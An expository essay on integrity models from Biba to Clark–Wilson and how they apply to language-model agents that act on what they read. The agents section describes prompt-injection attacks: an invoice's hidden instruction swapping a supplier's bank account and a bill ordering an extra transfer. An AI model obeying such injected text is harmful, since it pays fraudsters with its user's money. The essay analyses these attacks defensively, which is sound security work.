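# Integrity models from Biba to Clark–Wilson, and what they offer for AI agents

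## Integrity, confidentiality and the agent that acts on what it reads

In computer security, integrity means that data and programs change only in proper ways, and confidentiality means that information is kept from people who should not have it. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) distinguishes three threats to the information in a computer: unauthorised disclosure, modification and withholding. Integrity models deal with unauthorised modification. Each is a set of rules, exact enough for a computer to enforce, for which users and programs may change which data.

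The two classical integrity models are decades older than language-model agents. Kenneth Biba proposed in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) that data should flow only from higher to lower integrity. David Clark and David Wilson argued in 1987 that businesses protect their books differently, by changing data only through certified transactions and dividing duties among their staff. Protecting integrity has become a pressing problem again because agents read text from strangers and then take actions such as paying a bill, so whoever writes the text may be able to steer the action.

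### Subjects, objects and the reference monitor

The working vocabulary comes from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), writing for an expert panel in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, explained why this was dangerous. A malicious user with a legitimate account could write a program that subverted the operating system. Barriers around the machine would not stop such a user, so the defence had to be in whatever controlled how programs ran.

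The panel divided the system into subjects, which are active things such as users and running programs, and objects, which are things subjects use, such as files, devices and memory. A table with a row for each subject and a column for each object records whether the subject may read, write or execute the object. A component called the reference monitor checks every access against the list of authorised accesses.

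Anderson required three things of the reference validation mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter is worthless. The system must invoke it on every access. Any program that runs with the check suspended becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standard. The mechanism must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds for certifying the system as secure.

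Commercial machines of the time failed these tests. Anderson's example was the Honeywell HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while doing input and output on a user's behalf, which broke the second requirement. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would have broken the third, since it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. The requirements appear in nearly the same words in the US government's current catalogue of security controls, in the entry that CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces.

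### Why integrity reverses the secrecy rules

A reference monitor enforces whatever policy people give it. The best-known policy for secrecy, by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, gives each subject a clearance and each object a classification on a scale from unclassified to top secret. A subject may not read an object classified above its own level or write to an object classified below it.

Landwehr shortens the pair to "No read up" and "No write down". The second rule exists because of programs, though it may look excessive for people, whom the government has already vetted. An officer with a secret clearance may run a document viewer written by someone without clearance, and the viewer may quietly copy what it displays into a file its author can open. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, gave the name "confinement" to preventing a program from passing on information it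 receives from its caller.

Under these two rules, information can move only upward, which protects secrets but not accuracy. As Biba restated them, a subject may write to any object at or above its own level, so an uncleared program can corrupt a top-secret file that it cannot read, even though no secret leaks.

Biba's own example was a database of interstate transport routes. Many harmless programs consult it, so everyone should be able to read it, and that means a low secrecy level. Logistics programs would depend on it in a national emergency, so almost nobody should be able to change it. No single secrecy level satisfies both demands. Biba therefore gave each object a separate integrity level, set by the damage that sabotage of its contents could do, and gave each subject one that reflects how far its user can be relied on not to commit sabotage. The route database can then have a low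 secrecy level and a high integrity level at once. With integrity levels in place, the permitted direction of flow turns round:

| | Permitted flow | Forbidden flow | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | public file → secret file | secret file → public file | people without clearance learn the secret |
| Integrity | trusted file → untrusted file | untrusted file → trusted file | people and programs act on bad data |

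Secrecy depends on who can see a piece of data next, while integrity depends on where the data came from. Copying an accurate route table into a scratch file doesn't harm anyone who relies on the original, but copying the scratch file into the route table could send a convoy down a road that does not exist.

### Biba's definition, and the threats he left out

Biba started from the dictionary, where integrity includes an uncompromising adherence to a code of values. A person of integrity behaves consistently by some standard, whether or not the standard is a good one. Biba applied this idea to software. A subsystem, meaning a subset of the system's subjects and objects, has integrity if it can be "trusted to adhere to a well-defined code of behavior". An accounting program that rounds every amount down because its designers specified that it should has integrity in this sense, even if the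 accountants later decide the specification was wrong.

The definition rests on an assumption. Someone outside the system has already determined that the subsystem behaves properly, and the job of an integrity policy is to keep it that way. A threat, on this view, is any modification that the original check did not consider. Biba sorted threats along two lines, by whether they come from outside the subsystem or from within it, and by whether they work directly or indirectly. His computing examples fill all four places:

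| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| External | One subsystem alters another's database or executable code | One subsystem foists a malicious subroutine on another, which then runs it (a Trojan horse) |
| Internal | A program rewrites its own code | A program overwrites its own code by accident, through a badly initialised pointer (a stored memory address) |

He also compared a direct external threat to a knife attack and an indirect one to poison in the victim's food. To stop a direct threat, a monitor only has to check which subject is writing to which object. An indirect threat arrives through something the victim takes in willingly, so to stop it the monitor needs a record, at each access, of where the information originally came from and the path it took. Most of the overhead of integrity labels comes from that requirement.

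Internal threats arise when a subsystem is malicious or, as Biba thought more likely, simply incorrect. He found that access control applied while a program runs cannot, in general, address them. It can determine whether the payroll program may write to the payroll file, but not whether the program writes the right salary. Biba assigned that question to program verification, which shows in advance that a program meets its specification, and declared it beyond the scope of his MITRE report. In his comparison with the human body, the only protection against self-inflicted harm is some certification of a person's "ability and desire to take proper care of himself".

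Lampson had reached the same boundary four years earlier while working on secrecy. Even if a customer who runs somebody else's program, which Lampson calls a service, blocks all its unauthorised access to the customer's data, the service can still leak the data the customer gave it or fail to perform as advertised. Lampson saw hope of technical safeguards against the leak, but he knew of no general technical solution to the failure to perform, short of certifying the program. His one consolation was that wrong outputs leave the customer with evidence for a claim, while a leak generally leaves no trace.

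Leaving internal threats to verification was reasonable in the 1970s, when an expert could, at least in principle, check a program's text line by line against its specification. A language model has no such text to check, because its behaviour comes from numerical weights produced by training.

### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

An agent, as the term is used here, is a language model that calls tools to read data and take actions. To call a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format that names a function, such as "send payment", and fills in its parameters, such as an amount and an account number. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result, called the tool output, to the prompt, which is the text the model reads before deciding what to do next. The prompt therefore contains both the user's task and any emails, web pages and documents the agent has opened.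 Prompt injection exploits this mixture by using text in the data to make the agent follow an outsider's instructions. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), the agent usually ends up sending the user's data to the attacker or taking actions the user never requested.

The agent cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from instructions embedded in untrusted data, a failure that *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls attribution confusion. Tool output is an especially good place to hide an instruction because, as *AgentSecBench* (2026) notes, it often describes what the agent should do next. An agent that treats tool output as an authority lets anyone who can influence the output control the action. Biba anticipated part of this problem when he counted executing a program as a form of reading it, reasoning that a subject obtains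 its instructions by observing the object that holds them. On a conventional computer, a monitor can still let a program read a file but forbid it to run the file as code. A language model takes in instructions and information through the same channel, so any sentence it reads may work as either.

Some injections contain no command. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) separates attacks that make the agent choose a different action from attacks that only falsify one of the action's parameters. In the second kind, for example, the agent makes the payment the user wanted to the right person, but in the wrong amount, because somebody planted a false figure among the true ones. A filter that looks for suspicious commands has little to detect in such an attack.

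### The invoice for 4,200

Suppose a company has an agent handle its suppliers' bills. The agent reads suppliers' emails, updates the company's ledger of what it owes, and makes payments through a tool connected to the bank. An invoice for 4,200 arrives in the name of a known supplier, with a line asking for payment to a different bank account from the one in the company's records.

Companies already divide this work among software of roughly this kind. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists eight accounts-payable agents for a single enterprise system, including one that extracts information from invoices, one that validates it against purchase orders and contracts, and one that executes payments. *A2AS* (2025) sketches an attack in which a hidden instruction in a legitimate-looking invoice makes an assistant replace the supplier's account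 number with the attacker's, in a firm whose employees cannot verify every invoice by hand. In a transcript in *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), the user has asked for a bill to be sent, the bill contains an order to send $50 to another account first, and the model remarks that the text looks like an injection attempt. A single transcript does not show how often models notice such attacks.

In Biba's classification, the line about the new account is an external, indirect threat if a fraudster wrote it. The fraudster supplies text that the agent reads, and the agent does the damage with its own legitimate access, so the fraudster never accesses the ledger or the bank directly.

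The same agent can also go wrong with no attacker present. In one test in *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a supervisor asks an accounts-payable assistant to register a payment of 86,400 and to approve it if it falls within the supervisor's limit. The table of approval limits, the obvious first file to open, gives 100,000, but a later change notice cut the limit to 50,000, effective four days before the request. The assistant should register the payment, leave it unapproved and refer it to the finance manager. An assistant that stops reading at the first file approves the payment, even though every document it relied on was genuine. This is an internal threat that comes from error rather than malice. Access control can help, since a payment system that held the current limit would refuse the approval whatever the assistant had read. But no such simple rule would catch a wrong amount of 30,000, which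 is within the limit.

The secrecy rules allow the agent to copy the invoice's details into the ledger. The outside email is public and the ledger is confidential, so the information moves upward, which the Bell–LaPadula model permits. A rule that bars untrusted data from trusted records would block the new account number, but it would also block the figure of 4,200, which came in the same email and which the agent needs to do its job. The line about the account may even be true, since suppliers do change banks and an honest one would write much the same sentence.

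## Biba's position: data may flow only from higher to lower integrity

Biba held that data may not flow into a record that matters more than the data's source. The figure of 4,200 therefore has to stay out of the ledger, however plausible it looks, and so does the new account number. In his MITRE report, Biba developed this idea into three alternative policies, each with a few axioms about who may read, write and call what. All three are mandatory, meaning that users cannot relax them.

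### Why one label cannot do both jobs

The secrecy rules don't work for Biba's database of transport routes at either the lowest or the highest classification. At the lowest, everyone can read it, but only subjects belonging to the people the government has vetted least may write to it. At top secret, every subject may write to it, but only top-secret subjects may read it.

Shared programs raise the same difficulty. Biba's example is a routing subroutine in a common library. Many users use it for harmless purposes, but a logistics package calls it too, and whoever tampers with the subroutine can change what the package does. The subroutine therefore needs as much protection as its most important caller.

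Each of Biba's integrity levels has two parts, a class and a set of compartments. The classes borrow the names of the secrecy grades but measure the harm from tampering. Unauthorised modification of TOP SECRET information (TS) could cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, of SECRET information (S) serious damage, and of CONFIDENTIAL information (C) damage. Compartments divide information by function, such as logistics, simulation or budget control. The ordering, which Biba modelled on the one for secrecy levels, compares both parts:

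(c₁, K₁) ≤ (c₂, K₂) exactly when c₁ ≤ c₂ and K₁ ⊆ K₂

(S, {logistics}) is below (TS, {logistics, budget control}), but it is neither above nor below (C, {budget control}), because neither set of compartments contains the other. In an example from Young's *Modeling Integrity*, a subject with compartments A and B can neither read nor write an object of the same class with compartments B and C.

A subject's level depends on its user and its task. The user's trustworthiness sets a range of levels, and the subject should get the lowest level in that range that lets it do its work. Biba thought that the user's security clearance was a fair guide to the range, since a person who can be trusted not to disclose information is unlikely to sabotage it. "Human behavior cannot be so neatly divided", he wrote. This argument addresses only loyalty, so a loyal clerk who mistypes account numbers could still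 be given a high range.

Biba assigned an object's integrity level by its importance, but in his rules for reading, the level measures how far a reader can rely on the contents. *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes, separates quality from importance and suggests that an object's quality should be at least as high as its importance. A company would give a stranger's email a low level because its quality is low, however much money it concerns.

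### The axioms of the three policies

The policies govern three kinds of access. Observing and modifying are reading and writing. Invoking is a request for service from one subject to another, as when one program wakes another. The call changes the state of the subject that receives it, so Biba counted invocation as a special case of modification. Write il(x) for the integrity level of x and il′(s) for a subject's level just after an access:

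| Policy | s observes o | s modifies o | s₁ invokes s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | only if il(s) ≤ il(o) (A3.6) | only if il(o) ≤ il(s) (A3.7) | only if il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁) (A3.8) |
| Low-water mark | always, and then il′(s) = min{il(s), il(o)} (A3.1) | only if il(o) ≤ il(s) (A3.2) | only if il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁) (A3.3) |
| Ring | always | only if il(o) ≤ il(s) (A3.4) | only if il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁) (A3.5) |

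All three policies have the same rules for modifying and invoking. A subject may write to any object at or below its own level, and it may call only subjects at or below that level, so a less trusted program cannot get a more trusted one to do damage on its behalf.

The policies differ in how they treat reading. Strict integrity lets a subject read only at its own level or above. The low-water mark policy lets it read anything, but reading something at a lower level drops the subject to that level. If the two levels are incomparable, the subject drops to the highest level at or below both. Its level never rises again. The ring policy also lets a subject read anything, without changing its level. According to *Biba Model* (Millen, 2011), strict integrity is the policy that became well known as the Biba policy.

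The axiom on invocation, A3.8, requires a caller's integrity level to be at least that of the subroutine it invokes. Biba noted that an ordinary subroutine call takes two invocations, one to start the subroutine and one to return control to the caller, so each party needs the right to invoke the other. The two must therefore have equal integrity levels. A trusted program can invoke a less trusted one, but it cannot wait for a reply in the usual way.

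### Why no chain of copies defeats strict integrity

The axioms cover one access at a time, and an attacker can use several. Perhaps a program copies the email into a scratch file, a different program copies the scratch file into a report, and a clerk's spreadsheet reads the report. Biba defined an information transfer path to cover every such chain. It is a sequence of objects o₁, …, oₙ₊₁ and a sequence of subjects s₁, …, sₙ such that each sᵢ observes oᵢ and modifies oᵢ₊₁. His theorem T3.2 states that if strict integrity is in force and a path runs from o₁ to oₙ₊₁, then il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁). The proof is short:

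1. Take any link in the chain. Subject sᵢ observed oᵢ, so by A3.6, il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ).
2. The same subject modified oᵢ₊₁, so by A3.7, il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ).
3. The relation ≤ is transitive, so il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(oᵢ). Integrity never rises across a link.
4. Apply step 3 to every link in turn: il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(oₙ) ≤ … ≤ il(o₁).

The proof holds whatever the programs do, even if any number of them are malicious or colluding. But it depends on the labels being correct. If an administrator gives a forged file a high integrity level, the rules will protect it just as they would protect a true record.

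The same result holds for the low-water mark (T3.1), but step 1 of the proof has to change. A subject at TS may read an object at C, so il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ) can be false when the read begins. By the end of the read, A3.1 has lowered the subject's level, so il′(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ). The system then checks the write against the lowered level, which gives il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il′(sᵢ), and the rest follows as before.

That argument works only if the read came before the write. Suppose a TS subject updates a TS file at 9:00 and opens a C email at 9:05. Under the definition alone, there is an upward path from the email to the file, even though nothing in the email could have affected the file. Biba excluded this case by assuming that each access is indivisible and that each subject in the chain observes before it modifies. Strict integrity needs no such assumption because it prevents a TS subject from opening a C email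 at all.

No such theorem holds for the ring policy, because a subject at S may read an object at C and write what it read into an object at S without violating the axioms.

### The invoice under each policy

Suppose the company borrows Biba's classes for its payments system and ignores compartments. The supplier's email gets C, because anyone can write an email. The ledger gets S and the file of suppliers' bank details gets TS. The agent and the payment tool both run at S, so the agent can call the tool and get a confirmation back.

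| Step | Strict integrity | Low-water mark | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent (S) reads the bank details (TS) | yes | yes, and the agent stays at S | yes |
| Agent reads the email (C) | no | yes, and the agent drops to C | yes, and the agent stays at S |
| Agent enters 4,200 in the ledger (S) | yes, but it has never seen the figure | no, since S is above C | yes |
| Agent writes the new account into the bank details (TS) | no | no | no |
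| Agent calls the payment tool (S) with the new account | yes, but it has never seen the account | no, since S is above C | yes |

Strict integrity prevents the fraud but also leaves the bill unpaid. Splitting the work between two agents doesn't help. The company could run a reading agent at C that opens the email and saves the amount in a file, but the file's level could be no higher than C, so the paying agent at S could not open it. This is T3.2 with one more link. Somebody would have to deliberately raise the level of the amount, a step called endorsement, and the axioms do not provide for it.

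The low-water mark gives the same protection at a later point. The agent can read the email and write a summary of it into a C file, but once it has read the email, it cannot write to the ledger or make a payment. Restarting it at S restores those permissions, but the restarted agent no longer has the amount and must read the email again. An agent that needed the email only for background could make its payments before reading it, but this one needs the amount to pay.

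The ring policy lets the agent finish its work, but it also lets the fraud succeed. The axioms keep the agent from overwriting the supplier's true bank details in their TS file, yet the money still goes to the account named in the email. The agent passed that account number to the payment tool as a parameter, and the ring axioms do not restrict where a parameter comes from.

### Biba's criticisms of his own policies

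Biba had anticipated most of this. He wrote that the low-water mark "has rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. The set of objects a program may modify can shrink with every read, which makes general-purpose programming awkward at best. A program can also inadvertently make its own files inaccessible by reading something. He called this serious because the only recovery was to reinitialise the subject.

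Biba also considered a policy in which a subject may write to any object, and the object then takes the lower of its own integrity level and the writer's. He rejected it because careless programs would eventually reduce every subject and object to the lowest level in the system, and because the policy would only reveal improper changes, not prevent them.

Biba objected that strict integrity puts many objects beyond a subject's reach. Access is restricted further when secrecy rules also apply, as they would on the military version of Multics, the operating system he was working on. A process can then both read and write an object only if their secrecy and integrity levels both match. Directories add another restriction because a file's full name includes the names of the directories above it, so someone who can alter a directory can substitute a different file under the same name. Each directory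 must therefore have at least the integrity of what it contains, while secrecy can only stay the same or rise down the tree. A process in the middle of both scales may be unable to reach whole branches, some because they are too secret and others because they are not trustworthy enough.

The ring policy avoids that drawback by relying on each subject to check its own input, since no outside control stops it from reading corrupt data. Biba thought that some form of program verification must show that subjects do this. According to Purdue University's notes, the ring policy requires trusting subjects to process any input correctly, while the low-water mark policy requires trusting them only not to introduce bad data of their own accord.

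Biba accepted that burden only for the security kernel, the small core that enforces the policy, because it cannot avoid reading parameters from the untrusted programs that call it. He required the kernel to check that each parameter lay in memory the caller could access and had a value the specification allowed. The safest method was to copy the parameters into the kernel's own memory before checking them, so that the caller could not alter them afterward. A payment tool could do the same with an account number and confirm that it has the right number of digits, but this check would not establish whether the supplier had really changed banks.

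Biba recommended strict integrity because he judged that it gave the greatest practicable protection, particularly against Trojan horses, and that a simple rule applied everywhere was the easiest to certify. Environments that found it too cumbersome could use the ring policy instead and rely on programming conventions to prevent indirect sabotage. He expected programmers to adapt, writing that "programming difficulty is often transient".

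### Recording corruption without preventing it

Biba offered an audit version of the low-water mark for places where people broadly trust one another and any enforced policy would be impractical. It refuses no access, but gives every subject and object a current corruption level, cl. When a subject s observes an object o, the system sets cl′(s) = min{cl(s), cl(o)}. When s modifies o, the system sets cl′(o) = min{cl(s), cl(o)}. An object's corruption level records the least trustworthy information that could have gone into it.

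In the invoice case, the agent starts at S and falls to a corruption level of C when it opens the email. It then writes 4,200 into the ledger, whose corruption level also becomes C. If the agent overwrites the bank details, that file drops from TS to C, which is a clear warning. The ledger's level is less informative because it would be the same after an honest invoice, and any program that later reads the ledger takes on that level. The level shows that something could have affected a file, not whether it did. Biba noted that a detailed trace of what a program actually used would give a more precise value. He called the audit useless for preventing a compromise because it notifies people only after the event, which for a payment means after the money has gone.

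### Denning's lattice and a gap in the audit

The theory behind such labels came from work on secrecy. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, wrote A → B when information in class A may flow into class B. For the rules to be consistent, this relation must be transitive, because if data may go from A to B and from B to C, banning the direct move from A to C achieves nothing. When a program combines data from A and B, the result must belong to the lowest class into which both may flow, written A ⊕ B. If there are finitely many classes, including a bottom class, these conditions make them a lattice, meaning an ordered set in which any two members have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, treats Denning's axioms as the theoretical foundation for all lattice-based models.

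Denning's lattice model can express integrity if A → B means that B's integrity is at or below A's. The operator ⊕, which combines classes, then becomes Biba's min, so a total that adds a TS figure to a C figure is a C total. Denning described systems in which a process p may read a only if a → p and may write b only if p → b, and concluded that any flow from a to b satisfies a → b. Biba's proof of T3.2 takes the same two steps. Biba also used the structure shared by secrecy and integrity to combine a level of each into a single access level, so that the same verification method could check both policies at once.

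Denning also showed that information can move without anyone copying it. If b is not 0 before a program runs "if a = 0 then b := 0", b's value afterwards reveals whether a was 0, even when the assignment never happens. Denning called this an implicit flow. It undermines systems that update labels only on a write, such as Biba's audit.

Denning took an example from J. S. Fenton and split it between two processes. Adapted to integrity, it shows how a stranger's email can control a payment field. One process sets a flag called "ordinary" to no, opens the supplier's email, and changes the flag to yes only if the email does not contain the word "urgent". A fresh process then sets a field called "rush payment" to no, reads the flag, and changes the field to yes only if the flag is still no. The field ends up as yes exactly when the email contains "urgent".

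If the email said "urgent", the first process last wrote the flag before opening the email, so the flag's record is clean. The fresh process reads the clean flag and writes a clean yes. If the email did not say "urgent", the flag's record shows corruption, and so does the fresh process's record after it reads the flag, but that process leaves the field unchanged, so the field keeps its clean record. Either way, the audit log shows no contact between the email and the rush payment. Strict integrity and the enforced low-water mark both prevent this, since a process that has read the email cannot write to the trusted flag. Denning's remedy for systems that let labels move was to have the compiler examine both branches of every condition and insert the missing label updates, which requires a program whose branches the compiler can read.

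### Noninterference

Labels and paths describe how a system enforces integrity. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) offered a way to state the goal without mentioning either. One group of users does not interfere with another if removing the first group's commands from any sequence of commands leaves what the second group sees unchanged. One of the paper's examples is in effect about integrity. If the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file do not interfere with a user, nobody can use those commands to change what that user reads from the file.

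For a single program, Li, Mao and Zdancewic, in *Information Integrity Policies*, give a version that fits on a line. Let the program f take a low-integrity input a and a high-integrity input b, and produce a low-integrity output c and a high-integrity output d. Then f satisfies noninterference for integrity if

for all a, a′ and b: f(a, b) = (c, d) implies f(a′, b) = (c′, d)

When a changes, the low-integrity output may change from c to c′, but d stays the same. Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*, state the condition in terms of a program's memory, so that if two starting memories agree on all high-integrity values, the two final memories must too. Their version compares only runs that finish, so an email that made the payments program hang would not violate it.

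The agent fails this test even when it does its job correctly. Let a be the email and d the ledger. The ledger should record 4,200 if the email contains 4,200, and 5,000 if it contains 5,000, so the ledger depends on a low-integrity input and the program interferes. Goguen and Meseguer's framework allows an exception because it does not assume that influence is transitive. A policy can allow suppliers to affect the ledger only through a particular set of commands, such as those of an invoice-entry program. Such a policy does not ensure that the program enters the right amount.

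Noninterference also permits programs that corrupt data. A program that set every balance in the ledger to zero would satisfy the definition, because the result would not depend on the email. Li and colleagues, citing Clark and Wilson, argue that integrity defined as the mirror image of secrecy is therefore weaker than practice requires. According to Purdue University's notes, a program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but it can write a falsehood without reading anything. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, similarly distinguish contamination, the untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs, from suppression, the correct information that goes missing from them. They found that only contamination has a counterpart in secrecy.

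## Clark and Wilson's position: change data only through certified transactions and divided duties

Biba's axioms have the same gap as noninterference, since they let a clerk with a high enough integrity level set every balance in the ledger to zero. David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, wanted to prevent such changes. In "A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies", which they presented in April 1987, they wrote that no user, even an authorised one, should be able to change data in a way that loses or corrupts a company's assets or accounts. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) reprint the paper in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, along with the proceedings of the workshop, where 38 specialists critiqued it in October 1987.

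### Why businesses wanted a different policy

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, its criteria for rating the security of computer systems. The higher ratings required mandatory secrecy labels of the Bell–LaPadula kind. Three commercial security packages, RACF, ACF/2 and CA-TopSecret, received C ratings, which do not require such labels, yet companies used all three widely and thought them effective. Clark and Wilson inferred that, in the part of business computing that manages assets and accounts, preventing fraud and error usually mattered more than preventing disclosure.

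The popularity of three products is weak evidence of what companies needed, since companies may have bought what was on sale. After the workshop, Clark and Wilson said that the contrast between military and commercial practice should not be central, because both sectors need both kinds of protection. Their other argument was stronger, that accountants had worked out how to control fraud and error long before computers existed.

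### Two remedies from bookkeeping

A well-formed transaction changes data only in a constrained way that preserves its integrity. Bookkeepers used to write in ink and correct a mistake with a further entry, so the books doubled as a log and any erasure was a sign of fraud. Double-entry bookkeeping also requires every change to have two parts that balance. Someone who writes a cheque must make matching entries in the cash account and accounts payable, the record of what the company owes its suppliers. A clerk who issues an unauthorised cheque and records only the fall in cash will leave a discrepancy that anyone can find by balancing the books.

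Clark and Wilson call this agreement among the records internal consistency. In Young's bank example from *The Clark-Wilson Model*, the funds at the start of the day, plus deposits and minus withdrawals, should equal the funds at the end.

Books can balance and still be false. A computer normally has no sensors that could tell it whether a delivery of chairs reached the warehouse. Agreement between the records and the world, which Clark and Wilson call external consistency, therefore has to come from people. The method is separation of duty, and the paper's example is a purchase in four steps, each of which belongs to a different person:

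1. Authorise the purchase order.
2. Record the arrival of the goods.
3. Record the arrival of the invoice.
4. Authorise payment, but only if the other three steps went properly.

Someone who could do all four could order from a fictitious company and pay it without receiving anything. The books would balance, but the recorded stock would exceed the real stock. If a different person does each one, the fraud works only if all four conspire, and Clark and Wilson assume, as auditors usually do, that they won't.

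Dividing duties catches honest mistakes as well as fraud. In comments written after the workshop, Clark and Wilson described its most primitive form as two people performing the same operation. They thought it more effective to divide a task among people whose motives conflict. For instance, a warehouse manager who has to answer for missing stock has a reason not to sign for chairs that never came. Their most basic rule of separation is that whoever creates or certifies a program that changes the books may not run it on the real data.

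### The nine rules

To apply these remedies to a computer system, Clark and Wilson gave names to four of its parts:

- A constrained data item (CDI) is data that the integrity policy protects, such as the ledger.
- An unconstrained data item (UDI) is data outside the policy, which people may change as they like. Text typed at a keyboard is a UDI, and so is a supplier's email.
- A transformation procedure (TP) is a program that takes the CDIs from one valid state to another. It implements a well-formed transaction.
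- An integrity verification procedure (IVP) is a check that all the CDIs are in a valid state. In accounting it corresponds to an audit, in which someone balances the books and reconciles them with the outside world.

The rules divide the work between people and the system. Certification rules (C) require people to judge whether a particular application is sound. The system applies enforcement rules (E) at every execution, in the same way for every application.

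| Rule | What it requires | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Every IVP must properly confirm that all CDIs are in a valid state when it runs. | The company could take a corrupt ledger for a sound one and build on it. |
| C2 | People must certify that each TP takes CDIs from a valid state to a valid state, and must list the sets of CDIs for which this holds. | A payment program could reduce cash and leave the debt standing. |
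| C3 | People must certify that the list of who may run which TP separates duties properly. | One clerk could order, receive and pay for goods that do not exist. |
| C4 | Every TP must write to an append-only log whatever someone would need to reconstruct the operation. | Nobody could work out how a wrong balance arose. |
| C5 | A TP that takes a UDI as input must, for every possible value, either turn it into a valid CDI or reject it. | A stranger's text could reach the ledger unchecked. |
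| E1 | The system must ensure that only TPs change CDIs, and that each TP changes only CDIs for which people certified it. | A clerk could open the ledger in a text editor. |
| E2 | The system must let a user run a TP on given CDIs only if a list contains that combination. | The warehouse clerk could run the payment program. |
| E3 | The system must authenticate every user who tries to run a TP. | A clerk could pose as the finance manager and approve the clerk's own invoices. |
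| E4 | Only the agent who may certify a TP or other item may change the lists that govern it, and that agent may not run it. | A programmer could write a dishonest program, approve it and use it. |

The log needs no separate enforcement rule because it is an ordinary constrained data item (CDI), and the only transformation procedure (TP) that can change it appends entries.

Some of the rules overlap. Clark and Wilson pointed out that E2 makes E1 formally unnecessary, but kept both because E1 serves internal consistency and E2 external consistency. The workshop's assurance group, which considered how far anyone can predict a system's behaviour, thought that C2 already covered C5. It was also uncertain whether an IVP should check the records against one another, against the world, or both. Clark and Wilson conceded that "framework" might describe their work better than "model".

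### Users, programs and data in one list

Each entry in E2's list is a triple of the form (user, TP, {CDI₁, CDI₂, …}). It means that this user may run this program on these data items. For the four-step purchase, the list might contain:

| User | TP | CDIs |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Authorise order | orders |
| Warehouse clerk | Record delivery | orders, deliveries |
| Invoice clerk | Record invoice | orders, deliveries, ledger |
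| Finance manager | Authorise payment | ledger, bank details |
| Supplier clerk | Change bank details | bank details |

The list includes a fifth person because of a standard accounting test that William Murray, another participant from Ernst & Whinney, described in Katzke and Ruthberg's volume. Whoever can add suppliers to the payables file must not also be able to approve invoices for payment. Nobody on the list has a general right to write to the ledger. According to Purdue University's notes, users get permission to execute certain programs, whereas label-based systems give them access to read and write data.

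Each permission has to name the user, the program and the data together, because separate permissions can combine in ways that nobody intended. Suppose an accountant may use a correction program on the ledger. A warehouse clerk may use the same program on the delivery records, and may also view the ledger through an enquiry program. A system that stored only pairs would let the clerk alter the ledger, because the clerk may run the correction program, the clerk may reach the ledger, and the correction program may change the ledger. A system that stored triples would refuse, because no triple contains the clerk, the correction program and the ledger.

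The assurance group examined several secure systems whose built-in controls could enforce the E rules and declared the enforcement problem solved, although some of those systems existed only as designs. Participants in a second workshop, in January 1989, were less confident and agreed that ways of implementing the triples were still needed, according to *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (Ruthberg and Polk, 1989).

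These controls would not help if users could edit the list, so E4 prevents them from doing so. Clark and Wilson regarded E4 as the rule that makes the scheme mandatory rather than discretionary, because no sequence of operations lets a user change which programs may handle an item or who may run them. E4 also lets only those responsible for certification change the list, so nobody can put a program into use without the authority to certify it.

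Clark and Wilson admitted that the comparison with the military rules is imperfect. The proper division of duties depends on the application, so administrators have more discretion, and the system is less able to stop a security officer from misusing that discretion. Barring certifiers from running the programs they certify reduces this danger, since a corrupt officer would need somebody else to run the program.

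### The invoice as a double entry

Suppose the 4,200 invoice is for 60 chairs at 70 each, which the company bought to resell. Its ledger starts with 50,000 in cash, 30,000 in stock, 12,000 owed to suppliers and 68,000 of owners' equity, which is what would be left after paying every debt. Recording the invoice adds 4,200 to stock and 4,200 to debts. Paying it takes 4,200 off cash and 4,200 off debts.

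| | Opening | After the invoice | After the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 50,000 | 50,000 | 45,800 |
| Stock | 30,000 | 34,200 | 34,200 |
| **Total assets** | **80,000** | **84,200** | **80,000** |
| Owed to suppliers | 12,000 | 16,200 | 12,000 |
| Owners' equity | 68,000 | 68,000 | 68,000 |
| **Total debts and equity** | **80,000** | **84,200** | **80,000** |

The IVP's balance check tests whether the two totals are equal, and they are in every column. If a faulty program reduced cash but not the debt, assets would be 80,000 and the other total 84,200, and the IVP would detect the 4,200 difference.

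The email is a UDI. A clerk or an agent has to read it and give the "record invoice" program a supplier, an order number and an amount. These values are still UDIs, because the reader may have misread or invented them. C5 requires the program to handle every possible value. A reasonable version would check that the order exists, that no earlier invoice covers it, that the warehouse recorded 60 chairs, and that 60 × 70 equals the amount claimed. It would accept 4,200 and reject 42,000. The Advanced Administrative System, a sales system that IBM began in 1966, worked this way. Murray reports that it checked every field, returned bad input to the user with a reason, and processed either the whole transaction or none of it.

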